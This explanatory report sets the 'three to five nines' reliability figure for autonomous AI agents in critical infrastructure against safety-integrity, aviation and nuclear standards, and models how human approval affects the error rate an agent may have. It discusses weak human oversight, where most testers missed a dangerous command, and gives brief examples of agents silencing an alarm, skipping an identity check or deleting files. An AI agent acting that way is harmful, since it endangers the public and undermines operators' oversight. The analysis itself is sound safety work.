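# Reliability requirements for autonomous AI agents in critical infrastructure

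## What does "three to five nines" mean, and who says agents need it?

A reliability requirement sets how often a system may fail before its owner should stop depending on it. Engineers have written such requirements for aircraft, reactors and telephone exchanges for decades. The same question arises for AI agents that act without supervision, especially where a wrong action could cut off power or water. In February 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *New Paper*, a newsletter post about their research at Princeton University, that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need "3-5 nines" of performance, meaning 99.9% to 99.999%. The figure has since appeared in a US government consultation and in a think tank's summary of that consultation. How strict the requirement is depends heavily on what one counts, and the figure has less authority than its precision suggests.

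An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by using tools and acting on its surroundings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes agents as usually combining at least one generative model with "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. A language model by itself can only produce text, such as instructions for closing a valve. The scaffolding turns the model's output into a command, sends it, feeds the result back to the model and repeats the cycle until the task ends. Larger systems contain several agents and software to coordinate them, and organisations can run these systems with little or no human oversight.

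Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure endangers life or the economy, such as power, water, transport, telecommunications and payments. Failures usually spread because other systems depend on these. A power cut, for example, also stops pumps, traffic signals and card terminals. How reliable an agent must be depends more on the equipment it can affect than on the sector it works in. An agent that drafts billing letters for an electricity company works in critical infrastructure only nominally.

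The equipment of most concern is operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical processes. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published in December 2025 by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) with partners, adopts NIST's definition, "programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment", or that manage such devices. This includes industrial control systems, fire control and building management. The guidance's examples of dangerous cases include dams, wastewater treatment and road traffic. An error in operational technology can have a physical effect, such as opening a gate, while an error in office IT may leave a wrong record that someone can correct.

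### Nines and their units

Each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. A success probability *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 99.95% is about 3.3 nines, not 3.5. The downtime figures below for two to five nines follow Google's *Availability Table*, and the other figures are calculated.

| Nines | Success rate | Failures per million actions | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 99% | 10,000 | 3.65 days |
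| Three | 99.9% | 1,000 | 8.76 hours |
| Four | 99.99% | 100 | 52.6 minutes |
| Five | 99.999% | 10 | 5.26 minutes |
| Six | 99.9999% | 1 | 31.5 seconds |

The last two columns measure different things. Downtime measures availability, the share of time a system is up, which is what "five nines" normally refers to in telecommunications. Availability works badly as a measure for a service spread over the whole world, because some part of the service is nearly always up. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large online services, therefore recommends counting the share of requests that succeed. A service with 2.5 million requests a day and a target of 99.99% may then fail 250 of them. Availability is an even poorer measure for agents, because an agent that runs all year without interruption has perfect availability even if it sends one wrong command every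 day.

Safety engineers use two further measures, depending on how often the system has to act. For equipment that mostly waits, such as an emergency shutdown system, they use failure per demand, which is the probability that the system fails on one occasion when it is called on to act. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that a fault in such equipment may stay hidden for a long time and does no harm until an emergency, so engineers want to know how likely the equipment is to be broken at that moment. For systems that act constantly, engineers use failure per hour, because a failure can cause an accident directly.

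IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related control systems, classes a system as low-demand if it faces no more than one demand a year. In the wording that Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation* reproduces, demands must also come no more than twice as often as technicians test the system. Almost any working agent would face more demands than that, which would make it a high-demand system. The standard's failure rates also cover only dangerous failures, whereas an accuracy score counts harmless and disastrous errors equally.

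If a supplier promises "99.99%" without saying what it measures, the figure could mean very different things. If it is availability, the system can be down for 52.6 minutes a year. If it is success per hour of operation, the system can fail about seven times in eight years. If it is success per action, an agent that acts once a minute can take about 53 wrong actions a year. If it is success per demand, a shutdown system that the plant needs once every ten years can miss one shutdown in 100,000 years.

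An agent's reliability figure depends on whether it is measured per step or per task. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the steps fail independently, and any failed step ruins the task. An agent that succeeds at 99.9% of steps then completes only about 90% of tasks. To complete 99.9% of tasks, it must succeed at 99.999% of steps, so the same agent can have three nines per task and five nines per step. This model is pessimistic because agents can sometimes notice and repair mistakes.

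### The claim, and the distinction behind it

The Princeton post accompanied a study, which found that agents' accuracy was improving faster than their reliability. Accuracy is the share of tasks an agent completes correctly on average. Reliability, in the Princeton work, is how consistently, robustly and predictably the agent behaves. It covers whether the agent does the same thing on a second attempt, whether it copes with a rephrased instruction or a faulty tool, and whether its stated confidence tracks its success. Rabanser and colleagues say accuracy is broadly about how often agents fail, while reliability is about how they fail. They report the harm from failures separately, as safety.

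*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026; full conference paper) illustrates the difference with two agents that are each 60% accurate. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task. An operator can learn which tasks the first agent fails and send those to a person, but can't predict which tasks the second will fail. To measure this outcome consistency, the experimenter runs each task several times, takes the share *p* of successful runs, computes (2*p* − 1)² and averages over tasks. The first agent scores 1, since every *p* is either 0 or 1. The second scores (0.2)², or 0.04.

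A high score alone is not a reason to use an agent, because an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1. Failing on the same tasks each time helps the operator only if someone can recognise those tasks beforehand, and even then it helps little if they are emergencies.

Agents with the same accuracy can also differ in how much damage they do. The paper describes two file-management agents, each with 80% accuracy. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has twice deleted documents permanently and once overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild.

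The range of three to five nines is Rabanser and colleagues' answer to the objection that how an agent fails doesn't matter if it almost never fails. They write that someone might tolerate a 1% error rate, even if the errors were completely unpredictable. But when an agent works autonomously and the stakes are high, they think accuracy has to reach 99.9% to 99.999% "in order for reliability to become a non-issue". They do not think agents built on language models are on track to get there.

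The sentence describes the accuracy above which one could stop worrying about how an agent fails, which is not quite a minimum requirement. Read strictly, it allows for a less accurate agent whose failures are predictable and mild, though the post does not specify how much less accurate.

The consistency formula gives some support for a threshold of this kind. At a given accuracy, consistency is lowest when failures are spread evenly across all tasks. In that case an agent scores 0.64 at 90% accuracy, 0.96 at 99% and 0.996 at 99.9%, so any agent with three nines of accuracy is almost fully consistent by this measure. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rate, also becomes nearly automatic at three nines, because an agent that always claims certainty overstates its success rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

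Higher accuracy does not guarantee improvement in other properties. Discrimination, meaning how well stated confidence separates successes from failures, can be no better than chance at any accuracy below 100%. Accuracy also does not measure severity. At three nines, an agent still fails a thousand times in every million actions, and those failures may be misnamed folders or opened floodgates. Discrimination and severity probably matter most for infrastructure, so "non-issue" seems too strong at three nines.

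### How much weight the number can bear

The post presents the range as a judgement, introducing it with "our view" under the heading "Why we could be wrong" and ending the point by saying that time will tell. It does not derive the range from accident records or the cost of failures, and the range is not a legal standard. The range can't have been carried over from aviation either, because the post gives the aviation target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is a different unit and a far smaller number. The range is also wide. An agent that takes a thousand actions a day would fail once a day at three nines and once every hundred days at five nines.

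Later documents stated the claim more strongly. On 9 March 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and two colleagues responded to NIST's consultation. Their submission, Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), gives their own views and not the university's. They apply the range to critical infrastructure and to possible catastrophic harm to the public, writing that autonomous operation there "will likely require" three to five nines and that no current agent comes close. They omit the earlier clause about reliability becoming a non-issue, which makes the range much more like an entry requirement. The Technology Policy Institute's summary of the responses, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), also drops "likely" and says critical infrastructure "needs" 99.9% to 99.999%.

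The post refers to 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, but "accuracy" became "reliability" in the filing. The researchers score these very differently. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and the consistency part rewards an agent for taking the same steps in the same order at the same cost. Hardly any operator would require 99.999% consistency of that kind. The filing makes more sense if "reliability" has its everyday meaning of a success rate, so the range is best read as an accuracy requirement wherever it appears.

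The main text of the conference paper does not contain the "three to five nines" range. Rabanser and colleagues argue there only that requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. NIST does not appear to have taken up the number either. The abstract of its *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) records calls for guidance, information-sharing and standards, but mentions no threshold.

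Accuracy is the share of tasks completed correctly, so the task is the natural unit for the range. But the paper doesn't specify what counts as one task, which could be a single change to a pump's setting or a whole night shift at the waterworks. Anyone applying the figure to a real plant has to decide that first.

### What engineers mean by reliability

Classical reliability engineering has an older definition of reliability, the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Anyone using this definition must therefore specify the time and conditions. For equipment with a constant failure rate λ per hour, the probability of running for *t* hours without failure is e^(−λ*t*). At one failure per 10,000 hours, the same machine is 99.99% reliable over an hour, about 90% over a thousand hours and 42% over a year.

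The definition applies only if engineers can define what counts as a failure, know the operational profile (the distribution of situations the system encounters in use), and can specify the operating conditions under which the guarantee holds. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents built on language models do not yet meet any of these requirements.

Failure is ambiguous because an agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. In one of their examples, an airline's agent correctly changes a booking for a genuine caller but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. A security officer would count this as a failure, even though it would pass a test that checks only the final booking. The plant equivalent might be an agent that restores the pressure in a pipe after silencing an alarm it should not have touched.

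The operational profile is a problem because an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing it. Without a profile, there are no weights for averaging failure rates. For example, a hypothetical agent for a power network might fail on 0.01% of routine actions and 10% of actions during storms. If storms account for one action in a thousand, its overall success rate is 99.98%, which is above three nines (99.9%). If they account for one in fifty, the rate falls to 99.79%, which is below three nines. A score on a fixed list of test tasks therefore predicts performance in service only to the extent that the list resembles the tasks the agent meets there.

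A valve's data sheet states the temperatures and pressures at which it is permitted to operate, but agents have no comparable sheet. Their output varies between runs, the software and data around them drift, and suppliers frequently update the underlying models. Princeton University's signatories warned NIST that each update can change how an agent fails without much change in its accuracy.

The researchers offer their own measures as a working substitute while the field develops formal ones, without concluding that the classical definition is useless. They point out that software reliability engineering also began with counting defects, before it had much theory. Their objection applies most strongly to general-purpose assistants. An operator who confines an agent to one pumping station and a dozen permitted commands can write down what counts as a failure, log the demands and hold the software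 version fixed, which provides a good part of what the definition needs. But even a well-run station may have only a handful of records of rare states, such as a flood or two sensors failing together.

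## How do critical industries match failure rates to the damage a failure can do?

In industries that have run dangerous equipment for decades, engineers list the ways a system can fail, work out what each failure would do to people and property, and use that to set a limit on how often each may happen. In aviation, the limit for a fault that makes the crew change a routine flight plan is about a million times higher than the limit for one that brings the aircraft down.

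Under this approach, risk is the frequency of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. A failure that costs $1 million every ten years and one that costs $100 million every thousand years both cost $100,000 a year on average. If the damage rises a hundredfold, the frequency has to fall a hundredfold to keep the risk the same.

Engineers can rarely do this multiplication exactly, because deaths, injuries and lost output have no agreed common measure. They usually sort failures into severity classes instead and give each class a tolerable frequency, which is the rate that a regulator or operator is prepared to live with. Where that line sits is partly a question of money. In IEC 61511, the safety standard for chemical plants and other process industries, IEC (2003) describes a principle that many countries accept: operators should keep adding protection until its cost becomes disproportionate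 to the risk it removes. (IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, and it has since revised this edition.)

### From tolerable harm to a required failure rate

How often an accident can be tolerated determines how reliable the equipment that prevents it must be. For a safety system that acts only occasionally, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the formula PFD = *h*/*d*, where PFD is the average probability that the system fails on demand, *h* is the tolerable rate of accidents and *d* is the rate of demands.

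Suppose the pressure in a chemical vessel rises dangerously once every ten years, and the operator will tolerate one explosion every 20,000 years. The shutdown system must then fail no more than once in 2,000 of those occasions. If the vessel also has a relief valve that fails independently one time in 100, the shutdown system can fail a hundred times as often, or one time in 20, without exceeding the tolerable risk of an explosion.

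IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, groups such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one below. The testing company Intertek (2026) reproduces the standard's bands. For systems that act only occasionally, SIL 1 covers probabilities of failure on demand from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and SIL 4 covers those from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. For systems that act often or continuously, SIL 1 covers 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 4 covers 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸. The shutdown system in the example needs SIL 3 without the relief valve and only SIL 1 with it.

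The bands also have a lower limit. The current edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) doesn't allow anyone to claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ failures per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a safety function that a single system carries out. IEC explains that these limits represent what relatively complex systems can achieve at present, and that simpler systems might do better.

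The Princeton paper by Rabanser and colleagues incorrectly lists SIL 4 as a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵, or better than five nines. The standard defines SIL 4 as a probability of dangerous failure on demand between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, or four to five nines.

The committees and companies that know each industry, not the IEC, must decide which safety integrity level (SIL) a particular function needs. "SIL 3" therefore describes how reliable a protective function must be once someone has analysed the hazard.

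### The aviation ladder

Aviation has the most explicit scale. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on certifying the systems of large aircraft, sorts failure conditions into five classes. Those with no safety effect, such as an inconvenience to passengers, have no probability limit. The other four have limits per flight hour:

- Minor failures slightly reduce safety margins or add slightly to the crew's workload. The limit is about 10⁻³.
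- Major failures reduce safety margins significantly and may injure people. The limit is about 10⁻⁵.
- Hazardous failures may kill or seriously injure a small number of people, or overload the crew so badly that nobody can rely on them. The limit is about 10⁻⁷.
- Catastrophic failures kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit is about 10⁻⁹, one in a billion flight hours.

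Each step up in severity therefore cuts the permitted frequency a hundredfold. The FAA treats the figures as approximate, so a calculated value up to three times the limit can still pass in the hazardous class. Manufacturers do not have to calculate anything for minor failures, because ordinary industry practice satisfies the regulator.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from dividing an overall accident limit among individual failure conditions. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions, a round number, that could each cause a fatal accident, which limits each to one accident per billion hours. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, all at that limit, would have ten times the accident rate set by the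 objective.

The rate is an average over the working lives of all aircraft of a type, and the FAA wants each catastrophic failure to be so rare that nobody expects it to happen in that time. If 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 90,000 hours, they fly 450 million hours in total. At one failure per billion hours, there is about a 64% chance that a particular catastrophic failure never happens on any of them.

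An operator with one aircraft would never notice the difference between failure rates of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, but a manufacturer with thousands would. Similarly, a supplier whose agent runs in a thousand waterworks should expect a serious accident every ten years if the agent causes one every 10,000 years at each site.

### Reactors, air traffic, telephones and the grid

Nuclear regulators set their main targets for the whole plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, and one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000 years. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency have proposed the same core-damage figure for existing reactors and one ten times stricter for new reactors. Fleet size also matters, because 400 reactors that only just met the 10,000-year benchmark would average one core-damage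 accident every 25 years.

Regulators also limit the reliability that builders may claim for software inside the plant. European nuclear regulators have traditionally been very sceptical of any claim that a single software-based protection system fails less than once in 10,000 demands (99.99% reliability, or "four nines"), even though the industry's software engineering is among the most careful anywhere.

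Industries set availability targets for services whose main failure is an interruption. The FAA's traditional requirements for US air traffic control are 99.999% availability for critical services, 99.9% for essential ones and 99% for routine ones. In telephony, the Bell System designed its electronic exchanges to be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years, or three minutes a year. This is slightly better than the 99.999% availability, or "five nines", that became the industry's slogan.

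Grid planners in North America use a much looser target. They aim to have enough generating capacity that supply falls short of demand on no more than one day in ten years. The criterion counts any day with a shortfall, however brief, and excludes power cuts caused by storms and fallen lines. The target can be loose because a shortfall does limited damage. Operators usually cut off some customers in rotation, which protects the rest of the grid. The criterion does not cover a collapse of the whole grid, which would be far more serious.

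### The figures side by side

The most useful common unit is the average time between failures in continuous operation, but only some of the targets convert to it.

| Requirement | Limit in its own unit | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1, on demand | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ per demand | Depends on demand rate |
| SIL 2, on demand | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² per demand | Depends on demand rate |
| SIL 3, on demand | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ per demand | Depends on demand rate |
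| SIL 4, on demand | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand | Depends on demand rate |
| SIL 1, frequent or continuous | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2, frequent or continuous | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3, frequent or continuous | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4, frequent or continuous | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| Aircraft, minor | 10⁻³ per flight hour | 42 days of flying |
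| Aircraft, major | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | 11 years of flying |
| Aircraft, hazardous | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | 1,140 years of flying |
| Aircraft, catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 114,000 years of flying |
| Nuclear core damage (US benchmark) | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | 10,000 years |
| Nuclear protection software (usual limit on claims) | 10⁻⁴ per demand | Depends on demand rate |
| Air traffic control, critical | 99.999% availability | Depends on length of outages |
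| Air traffic control, essential | 99.9% availability | Depends on length of outages |
| Air traffic control, routine | 99% availability | Depends on length of outages |
| Telephone exchange | 99.999% availability | Depends on length of outages |
| Power grid, generating capacity | 0.1 days with a shortfall per year | 10 years |

A failure probability per demand can be converted to a failure rate over time only if the demand rate is known. The same SIL 3 shutdown system would fail ten times as often at a plant that needs it every year as at one that needs it once a decade. Availability alone doesn't give a failure rate either, because 99.999% availability ("five nines") allows one outage of about five minutes a year or more than 300 outages of one second each. The difference is an annoyance for a telephone exchange, but a controller that has to react within a second could have hundreds of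 dangerous moments a year instead of one.

The last column also compares very different harms. A grid shortfall every ten years and a core-damage accident every 10,000 years are both official planning figures, but an engineer can't use either one to decide how reliable a water pump must be.

### Where three to five nines falls

If the Princeton range of 99.9% to 99.999% is read as reliability per demand, it matches SIL 3 and SIL 4 and is as strict as anything in heavy industry. Its upper end is the highest reliability that IEC 61508 allows anyone to claim for a single system. The failure probability at that end is a tenth of the lowest that nuclear regulators have usually accepted for software.

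Three to five nines is a lax requirement when measured per hour. Even five nines, or one failure in 100,000 hours, just misses SIL 1, which requires a lower rate. In an aircraft, three nines per flight hour would be acceptable only for minor failures, and five nines would be acceptable for major ones. Air traffic control requires three to five nines of availability for its essential and critical services.

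The Princeton range is a rate per task, so comparing it with the standards requires knowing how often the agent acts and how many of its errors are dangerous. An agent that takes one action a minute at five nines makes about six errors in 10,000 hours. If every error is dangerous, that is 60 times the limit for SIL 1. If only one error in a thousand is dangerous, the rate of dangerous errors is 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within SIL 2.

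The share of errors that are dangerous therefore matters as much here as three extra nines of accuracy would. A requirement of "three to five nines" that ignores this share could be far too strict for one agent and far too weak for another. An operator would do better to set separate maximum rates for different failures, as the FAA does, with one for a wrong log entry, another for a drop in water pressure, and a much lower one for unsafe water reaching homes.

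### Whole functions and single parts

The strictest figures in the table apply to outcomes that several layers of protection help prevent. The FAA's one-in-a-billion figure is for a catastrophic failure condition of the aircraft, and US rules separately forbid any single failure from causing one. Designers have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, so they add backups, keep systems apart so that one failure does not cause another, and give the crew warnings and procedures.

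Redundancy makes extremely low failure rates possible. If two independent channels each fail three times in 100,000 hours on average, the probability that both fail during the same one-hour flight is about one in a billion.

But the calculation depends heavily on the two channels failing independently. If 1% of failures have a common cause that disables both channels, the probability rises to about 3 in 10 million, which is 300 times the limit. The FAA therefore counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent.

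For process plants, IEC similarly allows a SIL 2 system and a SIL 1 system together to do the job of a SIL 3 system, if failures that would disable both are rare enough. IEC 61511 tells designers to avoid relying on a single SIL 4 function where they reasonably can, because that level of performance is difficult to achieve and maintain for the life of the plant. They should first consider making the process itself safer or adding another layer of protection.

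The same standard requires much less of the ordinary control system, which runs a plant from minute to minute. Unless that system meets the safety standard, designers may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. They must also assume that it cuts the frequency of an accident by less than a factor of ten, or less than one nine. An agent that took over routine control would presumably fall under these rules, so the layers behind it would have to provide most of the accident prevention.

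The agent's own failure rate still matters when those layers are in place. In the pressure-vessel example, if a careless agent lets the pressure rise every year instead of every ten years, the shutdown system without the relief valve must fail no more than one time in 20,000 instead of one in 2,000. That raises the requirement from SIL 3 to SIL 4, which IEC advises plants to avoid.

### Targets that engineers meet partly on paper

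A system can be certified to SIL 3 without anyone having observed it for long enough to measure its failure rate. Engineers can estimate how often parts will wear out or circuits will break from records of similar hardware. But mistakes in a specification or in software are present from the start and cause a failure whenever the right conditions arise. The IEC acknowledges in the 2010 edition of its standard that the probability of such systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It still lets manufacturers treat the numerical target as achieved if they have met all of the standard's requirements, which are based on industrial experience and judgement.

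The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex aircraft system may be impossible, since nobody can list all of its states. Manufacturers may instead use development assurance, a planned programme of checks that the requirements are complete and that the design meets them. The checks become more rigorous as the possible harm from a failure grows.

Critics object that this reasoning is circular, because a system counts as SIL 3 if its makers followed the procedure for SIL 3. Following the procedure may well reduce errors, but it doesn't show that the failure rate is one in 1,000 rather than one in 100. The objection has merit, and the standards largely acknowledge it.

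Engineers say the failure rate was never meant to be the only evidence that a system is safe. Testing can rarely confirm the lowest rates directly, because it would take too long, so regulators look for several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. NRC staff write that neither testing nor an audit of the development process can provide adequate assurance on its own for complex digital systems in reactors. They recommend combining different kinds of evidence so that one fills the gaps in another.

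Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) took much the same view in an older guide for its inspectors, where it described computer-based safety systems as unsuited to traditional reliability assessment and asked for a case with several "legs". In their 2026 common position on safety software, ONR and other nuclear regulators say that testing the finished code is not enough to assess it, because the way people specify, design and write software also affects its safety.

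The FAA likewise treats its figures as a supplement to engineering judgement. Meeting them is some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough. The agency does not use probabilities for some equipment, such as emergency slides and lighting. Evacuations vary so much that it could not define scenarios for calculating how often this equipment would fail to protect people, so it requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead.

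This defence is reasonable for conventional software, where reviewers can trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. It is weaker for an agent built on a language model. The model's behaviour comes mostly from training, so reviewers have no written design to check line by line, and industry has little experience linking a training process to a rate of dangerous failures.

Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508, which clarifies how far the standard covers AI, closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). IEC's draft of that edition (2025) divides AI software into three classes. It covers the first, and it covers the second if developers also meet extra requirements from a separate specification. The third class is roughly the AI for which nobody can yet name adequate methods of assurance, and for this class the draft applies safety integrity levels (SILs) only to the hardware that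 runs the software. A general-purpose language model would probably belong in the third class, and if so, its developer could not obtain a SIL for it through the standard's process.

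## How does the required failure rate change when people step back?

If a person checks an agent's actions before they take effect, some of the agent's errors never reach the equipment, so the agent can be less reliable without causing more accidents. The larger the share of errors the person catches, the less reliable the agent can be. In recent experiments, people approving agents' work missed most of the errors.

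### From tolerable accidents to permitted errors

Suppose an agent takes *N* actions a year and gets a share *p* of them wrong. Reviewers and interlocks (devices that block unsafe actions) miss a share *m* of those errors, and a share *s* of the missed errors cause the accident that the owner is worried about. The expected number of accidents a year is then *N* × *p* × *m* × *s*. If the owner can tolerate *F* accidents a year, the highest error rate the agent may have is

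*p* = *F* / (*N* × *m* × *s*)

A hypothetical agent opens and closes switches on a regional power grid 200 times a day, or 73,000 times a year. A wrong operation can black out a city, which the owner will tolerate once in 100 years, so *F* is 0.01. An engineer reviews every action before it happens and misses one error in ten. The grid has enough spare lines that only one missed error in 100 causes a blackout. The agent can therefore get one action in 7,300 wrong, which is nearly four nines of reliability. At that rate it makes ten errors a year on average, and the engineer stops nine of them. The remaining error has a 1% chance of causing a blackout.

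If the owner removes the engineer, *m* rises to 1 and the agent needs nearly five nines. The share of errors that cause a blackout may also rise, because no one is watching to reconnect a line before the disturbance spreads. If that share rises to one in ten, the agent needs nearly six nines.

| Invented grid-switching agent | *N* | *m* | *s* | Permitted error rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
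| Engineer approves each action | 73,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 7,300) | 3.9 |
| No engineer | 73,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 73,000) | 4.9 |
| No engineer, and errors do harm more often | 73,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 730,000) | 5.9 |
| Engineer approves, ten times as many actions | 730,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 73,000) | 4.9 |

The last row shows that how often an agent acts matters as much as how severe an accident would be. An agent that acts ten times as often needs one more nine of reliability, as it would if the accident were ten times worse and the owner cut *F* to match. The number of actions is easier to overlook, because extra actions cost the owner very little. An owner who lets the agent fine-tune the network every minute instead of every ten minutes makes the reliability requirement ten times stricter.

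In the formula, *N* has to include the occasions when the agent should have acted but didn't, since a switch left closed can also cause a blackout. The value of *s* has to come from the errors that reviewers miss. Subtle errors may be more dangerous than obvious ones, and if they are, averaging over all errors would make *s* too low.

### Cars and chemical plants

Carmakers already include human control in their safety grades. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people (severity), how much of the time the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous (exposure), and how likely the driver or other road users are to avoid the harm (controllability). Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, or no level if ordinary quality management is enough.

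The controllability classes correspond roughly to ranges of *m*. At least 99% of drivers can avoid the harm in class C1, at least 90% in C2, and fewer than 90% in C3. A fault that could kill people in everyday driving is graded B in C1, C in C2 and D in C3. Losing the brakes on all four wheels is a typical grade D fault.

When a car has no driver, engineers have to put nearly every such fault in C3, unless other road users could get out of the way. A fault that was rated ASIL B becomes ASIL D, although the part has not changed. An ASIL mainly determines how rigorously the carmaker must develop and check the part, so rising two grades doesn't correspond exactly to adding two nines of reliability, but the reasoning is the same as in the grid example.

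Engineers at process plants do this calculation explicitly, using a method called layers-of-protection analysis. The pressure-vessel calculation in the previous section was a small example. A full analysis multiplies the frequency of the event that starts an accident by the probability that each independent layer fails, and by the probability that the other conditions for harm are present, such as a spark or people nearby. For an agent, the frequency of the starting event is *N* × *p*, the product of the layers' failure probabilities is *m*, and the probability of the remaining conditions is *s*.

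Analysts usually assume that an operator responding to an alarm stops no more than nine accidents in ten. They allow that much only if the alarm is clear, the operator has enough time and a written response to follow, and the cause of the problem has not also disabled the alarm. An engineer who approves switching operations based on the agent's own summary would not meet the last condition, because if the agent has misread a sensor, its summary will repeat the mistake.

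### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation by the human's role for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for controlling undersea vehicles from a distance, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example that regulators could use. For AI agents it adopts the scale of Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which has five levels named after what the user does:

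- **Operator.** The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request.
- **Collaborator.** The user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
- **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences.
- **Approver.** The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
- **Observer.** The user can watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

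Other scales combine autonomy with ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one that runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that can do all tasks without oversight. Feng and colleagues separate the two, arguing that a developer can give a very capable agent little autonomy by making it consult the user before each action. Their approach is more useful here because an owner can change *m* without changing the model.

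They consider the operator level well suited to high-stakes work that needs expertise, and the approver level to large numbers of lower-stakes decisions. The engineer in the grid example is an approver of high-stakes decisions, a combination they don't recommend. They also leave open how an agent would reliably identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Wrong actions that the agent doesn't submit raise *m*, because the approver can't catch them. If the agent submits 80% of its wrong actions and the approver catches 90% of those, 28% of all its wrong actions get through.

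Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find out how much help an agent needs. The tester first runs the agent alone, then lets a person approve its actions, then lets the person advise it, and so on until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. An owner could use this to pick the agent's level of autonomy at a given plant. The result would be too optimistic if the person in the test were more alert than the person on the night shift.

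Rabanser and colleagues use a simpler division between augmentation, where an agent helps a person who reviews its output, and automation, where the agent's output takes effect directly. They say augmentation tools can be less reliable, and they credit human review with making coding assistants popular despite their imperfect reliability. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks might be a useful assistant, they write, but would be unacceptable on its own.

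Under the formula, human review raises the agent's allowable failure rate by a factor of 1/*m*, where *m* is the share of errors the reviewer misses. A reviewer who misses one error in ten adds one nine of reliability, and one who misses half adds 0.3 of a nine. An approver who clicks "yes" to everything adds nothing, so the agent must be as reliable as an autonomous one, even if its supplier sells it as an assistant.

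### How many errors do people catch?

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest recent test of how well people review an agent's commands. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was explaining why its coding agent, Claude Code, would have an automated classifier check commands instead of asking users to approve each one. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

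If the grid engineer caught 13.6% of errors, *m* would be 0.86 and the agent could get one action in 63,000 wrong. Without an engineer, it could get only one in 73,000 wrong. The engineer would therefore lower the reliability required of the agent by about 0.06 of a nine.

The testers worked in an artificial environment where nothing of theirs was at risk, so they may have been more careless than someone looking after a real plant. Figures from real use also suggest carelessness, though less clearly. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, but most of those requests are probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. They may also reject plans for reasons of taste rather than safety.

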